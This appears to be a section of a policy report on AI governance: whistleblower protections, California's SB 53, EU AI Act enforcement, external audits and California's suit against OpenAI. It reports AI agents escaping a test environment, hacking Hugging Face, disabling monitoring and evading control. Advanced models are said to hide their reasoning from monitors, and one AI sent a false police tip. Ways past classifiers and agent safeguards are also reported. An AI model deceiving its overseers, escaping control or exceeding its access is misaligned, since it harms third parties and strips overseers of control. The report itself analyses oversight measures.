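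The Future of Life Institute looked at whistleblowing policies more broadly, and also at what had happened to people who complained.

| Company | SaferAI score for speaking up | Whistleblowing policy in mid-2026 | Cases that reviewers held against the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | Published | None named |
| xAI | 75% | Not published | None named |
| OpenAI | 25% | Published | The alleged firing of Ryan Beiermeister, a policy executive |
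| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | Some details or related channels disclosed | Complaints of retaliation, and dissent over military contracts |
| Meta | 10% or less | Some details or related channels disclosed | Enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, and other suppression of dissent |

Only two of the nine companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a policy on raising concerns. The reviewers liked the range of reporting channels, some of them anonymous, and that staff could use them to report breaches of a safety framework. But even the leading companies scored at or near zero on standards for investigating reports and on checking that the system works, and a reporting channel is of little use to researchers if nobody has to investigate what they report.

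A company with no known case in the table's last column may treat dissenters well, or may have frightened them into silence. The reviewers disagreed about how to grade companies such as DeepSeek and Mistral, for which they had found no incidents and hardly any other evidence. The institute also concedes that its method may undervalue safety culture because culture is hard to measure.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

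In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. People who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which for some was most of what they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and expected to lose his equity.

Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and said he was embarrassed that he hadn't known about the clause. Within days the company began releasing former employees from the terms. But the threat of losing equity could have kept people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out. Until the releases began, outsiders couldn't tell whether former staff were silent because they had no complaints or because they had signed.

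On 4 June 2024, 11 current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the 13 signed anonymously. The letter argued that ordinary whistleblower laws weren't enough because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers that worried the signatories were legal.

"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a 2024 open letter from current and former employees of AI companies, asked the companies to end agreements that forbid criticism over risks and to support a culture that tolerates open criticism. It also asked them to give employees an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed. OpenAI said it already had an anonymous hotline. The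 request for no retaliation is the most contentious, because an employee who goes public decides alone that the internal channels have failed, and may reveal secrets that help attackers or rivals.

### California's whistleblower rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or from using contracts to prevent such reports. The same protection covers reports that the company has broken SB 53. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report but doesn't have to prove it.

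The law roughly defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. This addresses the main complaint in the letter, because the danger does not have to involve a crime.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and tell the company's officers and directors about reports at least every quarter. These duties bear on the weakness that the Future of Life Institute found, because they set deadlines for dealing with reports as well as requiring companies to receive them. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

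The protection has narrow limits:

- It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who stumbles on a problem may not qualify, and nor may a contractor.
- It covers reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to managers or colleagues with the power to investigate. It doesn't cover reports to journalists.
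- It covers catastrophic risks. An xAI employee who had objected to the image editor would probably have had to rely on California's general law for people who report illegal conduct.

The restriction to certain jobs is the hardest to defend. Companies increasingly place safety work inside product and research teams, so the first person to see a dangerous result may have a job title that doesn't mention risk. An engineer who isn't sure they are covered will probably say nothing, or tell a friend on the safety team and hope the friend reports it.

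### Resignations and anonymous sources

Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported that researchers responsible for safety at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly resigned within about a week in February 2026 and warned of the risks. One was Mrinank Sharma, who had led the research on Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. In a public letter, he wrote that the world was in peril and that he had often seen how hard it is to act on one's values, both at Anthropic and elsewhere. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to put advertising in ChatGPT.

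Sharma's and Hitzig's resignations are weak evidence about their companies, because neither described a safety method that managers had refused to use. The 2024 departures from OpenAI's Superalignment team were more informative, because several people complained of a shortage of computing power, which others could check against the company's promise. Resigning in protest may also harm a company's safety culture by removing the people most willing to object.

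*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on 24 November, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They said many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Staff were debating whether to keep such models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. The sources said the models were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and the most advanced sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared they would put profit before safety.

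OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that it might slow down or hold models back even to its own detriment, and that it had delayed the start of a recent model's training to improve security. Neither company disputed the worry in these replies. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment had publicly quoted its chief executive's warning that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. Employees and leaders thus seem to agree about much of the danger but disagree about how much the company should give up because of it.

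The account also supports the rival view that methods are immature. According to Mills, researchers haven't found a technical way to control the most advanced models, though some insiders think they will. A company with a perfect safety culture would lack one too, and could only be more willing to wait until somebody found it.

#### How far such accounts reach

Two dozen sources can establish that a debate is taking place, but not how many people are on each side. Suppose the two companies have 8,000 employees between them. If 2% were seriously alarmed, that would be 160 people, and a good reporter could find 25 of them. The reporter could find 25 just as easily if 60% were alarmed. Some of Mills's sources also worked outside the companies. People who talk to journalists are probably more worried than their colleagues, but fear of losing a job or equity may keep equally worried colleagues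 quiet, so it isn't obvious which way the sample leans.

Insiders' accounts are much better evidence for specific facts than for a company's mood. One copy of OpenAI's exit agreement was enough to prove that the clause existed, however many employees were happy there. Mood can vary within a company. In the English hospitals, intensive care units in the same programme reacted to the same infection figures in completely different ways, and the teams of a large AI company may differ as much.

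A developer with about 60 teams could study this variation by giving them all the same anonymous survey each year, run by an outside body, and publishing the response rate. It could then check whether teams with a better climate escalate alerts faster or report more odd results to the people who approve releases. Sixty teams would be about as many units as the American nuclear study had, and the people compared would work with the same models, under the same executives and competitive pressure.

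## Laws, outside auditors and courts

Some of the employees who spoke to Axios in November 2026 feared that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic would put profit before safety. Many advocates of regulation expect this no matter who the executives are. They think a good safety team or a strong committee won't survive competition for long unless someone outside the company can enforce its promises.

### The argument from competition

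The argument has four premises:

1. Safety costs a developer time and money.
2. While one developer waits, its rivals win customers and investors.
3. A voluntary promise therefore holds only until it becomes expensive to keep.
4. A penalty that every rival faces makes breaking the promise expensive too.

Suppose two developers each decide whether to use a costly safeguard. The table gives invented yearly profits for one of them, in millions of dollars.

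| Choice | Rival uses the safeguard | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Use the safeguard | 100 | 40 |
| Skip it, with no penalty | 140 | 70 |
| Skip it, with an expected penalty of 50 | 90 | 20 |

Suppose two competing developers would each earn $100 million if both used a safeguard and $70 million if both skipped it. If only one used it, that developer would earn $40 million and its rival $140 million. Without a penalty, each earns more by skipping the safeguard whatever the other does, so both skip it. An expected penalty above $40 million reverses this. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so a $500 million fine with a 10% chance would be enough, because the expected penalty would be $50 million. But if the law reaches only one developer, that developer earns $100 million less than its rival, which is why companies so often bring up foreign competitors.

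The four developers that loosened their commitments to pause give the third premise some support. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs made a version of the whole argument in June 2026, when it sued OpenAI over harms to ChatGPT's users and blamed the company's "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race". It also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. A penalty on him would affect his decisions even if the company could easily afford a fine.

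#### Three replies

Reputation does only part of the law's job. In the example, a scandal that cost a developer more than $40 million in lost business would have the same effect as a fine. OpenAI accepted significant delays to its research after the Hugging Face break-in, before any court had ordered it to do anything. But Grok gained users while it was producing abusive images, because the people it harmed were mostly not its customers. Customers also can't punish failures they never hear about.

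Others doubt that regulators know enough to set sensible rules. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Union's AI Office, which supervises the largest models sold in the EU, had 36 people in its evaluation unit just before its enforcement powers began. Any leading developer can assign far more people to a single model. One answer is to let companies design their own practices and have the government check them. Experts also move between regulators and developers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, lists one contributor who has since joined the state office that receives incident reports, another who joined Anthropic and a third who joined OpenAI.

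The remaining worry is that companies required to file documents may hire lawyers to write them instead of researchers to improve their tests. As with a company's own risk management, box-ticking is less of a danger where the rule sets a measurable target.

### What companies did with their promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments included having people inside and outside the company attack its models to find weaknesses, protecting model weights, sharing information about risks, and publishing what the models could and couldn't safely do.

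In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on the eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They counted only evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports, so each company controlled its own score.

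The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company could score zero without breaking its promise, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence that it kept the promise. The companies had agreed to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights. Some of the 11 companies barely develop their own models, so they had little to protect.

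The scores may also be too generous. One indicator is whether a company "advances AI safety research", and a company could meet it by publishing a few papers while refusing its safety team's requests for chips. The study also does not show what difference the promises made, because companies may have been doing many of these things anyway. Partly to answer this question, Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories report after six months what they did under each commitment.

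The study is therefore better evidence that nobody could check the promises than that companies broke them. The White House created no way to monitor compliance, and much of the wording was too vague to tell whether a company had complied. Bengio, Clare and colleagues found in early 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had started to require parts of it by law.

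### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk. Developers of these models must test and secure them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The duties began in August 2025, but the AI Office couldn't enforce them for the first year.

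The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show another way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter contains ten commitments. A signatory writes a safety framework with measurable levels of risk, decides in advance which levels it will accept, and sends the AI Office a report on each model explaining why it considers the model's risk acceptable. It generally also has to bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory can't find anyone qualified. A first report on a serious incident is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm.

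Safety research affects signatories' obligations mainly through their promise that their evaluations will be at least "state of the art". If researchers publish a much better way of drawing out a model's dangerous abilities, a company that keeps using the old one may fall below the required standard, even if the rules haven't changed. None of the other rules discussed here gives a new method such a direct route into use. This route depends on the AI Office being able to tell which methods are state of the art, and being willing to challenge companies that know their own models much better than it does.

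#### The AI Office's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had the powers listed below, as Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese news report, explains.

| Article of the AI Act | What the AI Office can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it |
| 93 | Order a company to correct problems, or to restrict or withdraw a model |
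| 101 | Fine a company |

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million. In the invented example, where skipping the safeguard gains a developer at most $40 million, a 7% chance of that fine would be enough to deter the developer. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU can also evaluate models before their release.

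Enforcement has started gently. On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who advises companies on compliance. Each was titled "Simple request for information", although Mätzler found them less simple than the title suggests. As far as is publicly known, the office hasn't yet fined anyone under these rules.

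The Hugging Face break-in happened three weeks before the powers began. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, and urged the office to be more active. The office has since opened complaint channels for the public and for businesses that build on other companies' models, and a confidential channel for insiders. These may help its small staff decide what to investigate.

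Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also prohibited AI systems that make sexually explicit images of people without their consent, or child abuse material. This kind of rule is easier to enforce because developers already have methods that block most such requests, and anyone can test whether a product still produces the material. Regulators have no equally simple test to require for an agent that might deceive its developer.

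### California's SB 53

SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies have to:

- publish a safety framework that covers their thresholds, safeguards, security, use of outside assessors and internal use of models
- publish a report with each new frontier model
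- send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. A company must now either keep commitments that used to be voluntary or formally revise them, and it has 30 days to publish a material revision with its reasons.

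Still, $1 million is very little for a frontier developer. In the invented example, a company gained $40 million by skipping a safeguard, so the fines would outweigh the gain only if it were punished for more than 40 separate violations. Ziosi presents the law mainly as a way to produce evidence about risks for lawmakers to use in writing later rules. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

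#### The incident the law didn't cover

The first big test of SB 53, California's AI safety law, went badly. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers, and California said this didn't meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury. The agents stole credentials and data, but nobody was hurt. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls can also count, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if it clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe.

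State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to get outside audits and to report incidents within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. Wiener says that settling for the narrower SB 53 was a mistake.

OpenAI once opposed SB 53 but now agrees that the law is too narrow. In August, OpenAI became the first major developer to ask for changes, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). It wants companies to monitor models still in training or testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face break-in and probably the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, but not the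 false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police, because the tip exposed no confidential information.

OpenAI's request fits the argument from competition. The company was already paying for much wider monitoring, so it had little to lose from a law that made its rivals pay for the same thing. A cynic could also say that OpenAI was trying to look responsible after a disaster.

#### Do enforceable promises become vaguer?

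If a company can be fined for breaking its framework, its lawyers have a reason to remove anything specific from it. An early dispute shows how vague wording could help a company. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated "high" for hacking ability. The group read OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment for any such model. OpenAI answered that the framework required them only if the model could also work alone for long periods. It said it was confident that it had complied but called its own wording ambiguous, and clearer wording would have left it with less of a defence.

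There isn't good evidence yet that companies have become vaguer for this reason. Google DeepMind removed figures from its thresholds in September 2025, when the EU code was in place and SB 53 was about to become law, and Anthropic replaced its policy about two months after SB 53 took effect. The timing is suggestive, but xAI dropped its specific thresholds in August 2025, before California's legislature passed SB 53. Anthropic also gave other reasons that fit its situation well, though no company is likely to admit to this motive.

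Researchers could check whether SB 53 has led companies to write vaguer frameworks by scoring how specific each framework was before and after the law, and comparing companies above the $500 million revenue line with those below it. A law could also reduce the temptation to be vague by setting a minimum standard. SB 53 specifies which subjects companies must cover but not how strict they must be, so a vague threshold can satisfy it as well as a precise one.

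### External audits

An external audit is an assessment by a body that doesn't answer to the developer. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that these auditors check a developer's claims about its safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the best work in the industry.

The auditors would examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to chatbots. They would look at the whole company, including its hardware and decision-making, because a model that does well in tests may still cause harm if the company is badly run. The proposal came out six months before the Hugging Face break-in, which an audit limited to public products would have missed because the models involved were unreleased.

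The proposal's four levels of assurance differ in how much of a company auditors examine and how much they rely on what the company tells them.

| Assurance level | How the auditors work | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | They depend heavily on what the company tells them, and mostly assess a particular system | The best current practice |
| 2 | They see more non-public information, take less on trust and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
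| 3 | They take still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | They can rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Most outside assessments cover little of even the first level, because the assessors have only public documents and products. When developers allow more access, they usually negotiate a separate contract for each case and can influence when the work happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish. A second-level audit of OpenAI's test environment might have included interviews with the on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June. The outside researchers' six-day investigation didn't cover that decision.

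#### Keeping auditors honest

An auditor paid by a developer has a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and wait before taking a job at a developer. They also want somebody to try other ways of paying for audits, and a separate body to audit the auditors. Congress created such a body for American accounting firms in 2002, after the scandal at Enron, whose accounts had passed an outside audit every year.

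Audit results would also expire. The auditors would state what each conclusion depends on, and the conclusion would lapse when that changed.

Insurers and governments could make audits worth paying for even if no regulator requires them. Insurers could refuse to cover an unaudited developer, and governments could refuse to buy from one, although a developer with enough private customers might manage without government contracts.

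The proposal's many co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which assess models, and of a company that works on insurance for AI, so some of them would gain work if developers adopted it. They acknowledge that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise". No developer has been through a full audit of the kind they describe, so nobody can yet show that audited AI developers have fewer incidents. The case for audits rests on other industries, where the record is mixed. For example, the outside adviser on the Nimrod safety case approved it without reading the reports.

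### Government institutes

Several governments have set up bodies to study and test advanced AI. The best known is Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, which also provides part of the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Unlike ordinary regulators, these bodies employ technical researchers and have mostly tested models by agreement with the companies.

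Two accounts from September 2025 show that government testing can improve safeguards already in use. OpenAI said the American center had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. Combined with another technique, the flaws let an attacker take control of the agent's session about half the time, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic said testers from the two governments had found ways past its constitutional classifiers, and that it had restructured part of its defences in response.

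The companies published these accounts themselves and chose what to include, and they may prefer to announce flaws they fixed quickly. But the episodes cover nearly every step from a finding to its use. The testers had deep access, including to early versions of the safeguards, and they reported to engineers who could change those safeguards.

The institutes' weakness is that a company expecting an embarrassing result can offer them less access or none. In those arrangements, the testers also couldn't require a fix or delay a release. A regulator has powers the testers lacked but may not have their expertise. The AI Office is supposed to have both powers and expertise, so the size of its evaluation unit matters more than it would for a purely advisory body.

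*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) uses public information to assess how well 24 countries were prepared for the risks of frontier AI. Most had suitable institutions on paper but were weaker at evaluating systems, verifying claims and holding anyone to account. Fewer than 30% had a reasonably stable arrangement for reporting incidents and near misses. A country without such an arrangement will usually have to rely on the developer to tell it what went wrong, as Australia did.

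### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws instead of SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other law concerns public nuisances, meaning interference with rights that a community shares.

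The state alleges that:

- OpenAI knew its experimental models were dangerous and tested them without the safeguards it puts on public products, in an environment that they could escape from
- it missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents were getting out
- it broke its own internal policies
- it misled the public by saying that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight.

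The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It also says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with blog posts and other public material.

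An OpenAI spokesperson said California's suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports since July, strengthened its safeguards, and worked constructively with the attorney general's office.

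Four days earlier, campaign groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the same Unfair Competition Law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Unlike the attorney general, private groups have to show that they lost money or property because of the conduct.

#### What the court would have to decide

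The claim that OpenAI misled people is probably the easier one to judge. The court would compare what the company said about its testing with what it did, and ask whether people were likely to be deceived. California wouldn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone.

To decide the unfairness and nuisance claims, a court would have to judge what safeguards were reasonable. California courts commonly weigh the harm conduct causes against its usefulness. Testing whether a model can hack is useful, and there are good reasons to do it without filters. The court would then ask whether OpenAI could have run the same tests with much less risk to others, at a burden it should have accepted.

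OpenAI can argue that it couldn't have, because its agents exploited flaws nobody knew about and its monitoring methods weren't good enough. This defence relies on the immature-methods explanation. The state can point to the alert of 27 June, when staff understood what the agents were doing and let the test run, although stopping it would have taken no new research. The state may find it harder to rely on the stricter rules OpenAI adopted afterwards. Californian law generally doesn't let courts treat later repairs as proof of fault, because that would discourage companies from making them.

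OpenAI's point about other labs raises the question of how much common practice should count. According to CyberScoop, METR has told Congress that many frontier developers mostly rely on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on instructions to restrain them. If courts defined "reasonable" by common practice, companies could avoid liability by all being equally careless. American courts have long been wary of this. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the boats had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court thought they should have. The case came from maritime law and doesn't bind a Californian judge, but its reasoning, that an industry should adopt a precaution that is available and affordable, would help the state.

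For the nuisance claim, the state also has to show a continuing danger to a large part of the public. The July attack hit one platform, and OpenAI will presumably say it has fixed the problem. California counters by citing more than 80 incidents and claiming that nearly anything connected to the internet could be at risk next time. Nuisance claims against whole products have sometimes worked. In 2019, three former makers of lead paint settled one in California for $305 million.

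#### Money, orders and candour

The state is asking for up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, as well as any profits from the practices and a court order to change them. The size of the penalty depends on what the court counts. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which OpenAI would hardly notice. If the court counted a million misled users, the maximum would be $5 billion. Courts do sometimes count this way. In 2022 a Californian appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, based on the number of misleading communications about its pelvic implants.

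A court order could matter more than the money, because a judge could require OpenAI to monitor every test or to isolate its test computers in a particular way. That would give a safety method legal force at one company. The documents the state obtains might also show why staff let the June test continue.

Lawsuits are slow and come only after something has gone wrong. They are appropriate for break-ins, where the victim survives and can be compensated. The threat of paying damages would be too weak a deterrent against a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth, so preventing one would depend more on rules that apply beforehand.

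The suit may also make developers less open. Bonta cites as evidence OpenAI's October disclosure that agents had disabled monitoring, and its published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A rival that had found the same things and kept quiet would have given him less to quote. But his complaint is about the gap between what OpenAI said and what it did, so a company that admitted its problems from the start would in principle be safer from such a suit. A law requiring every developer to disclose the same things would remove the advantage of keeping quiet.
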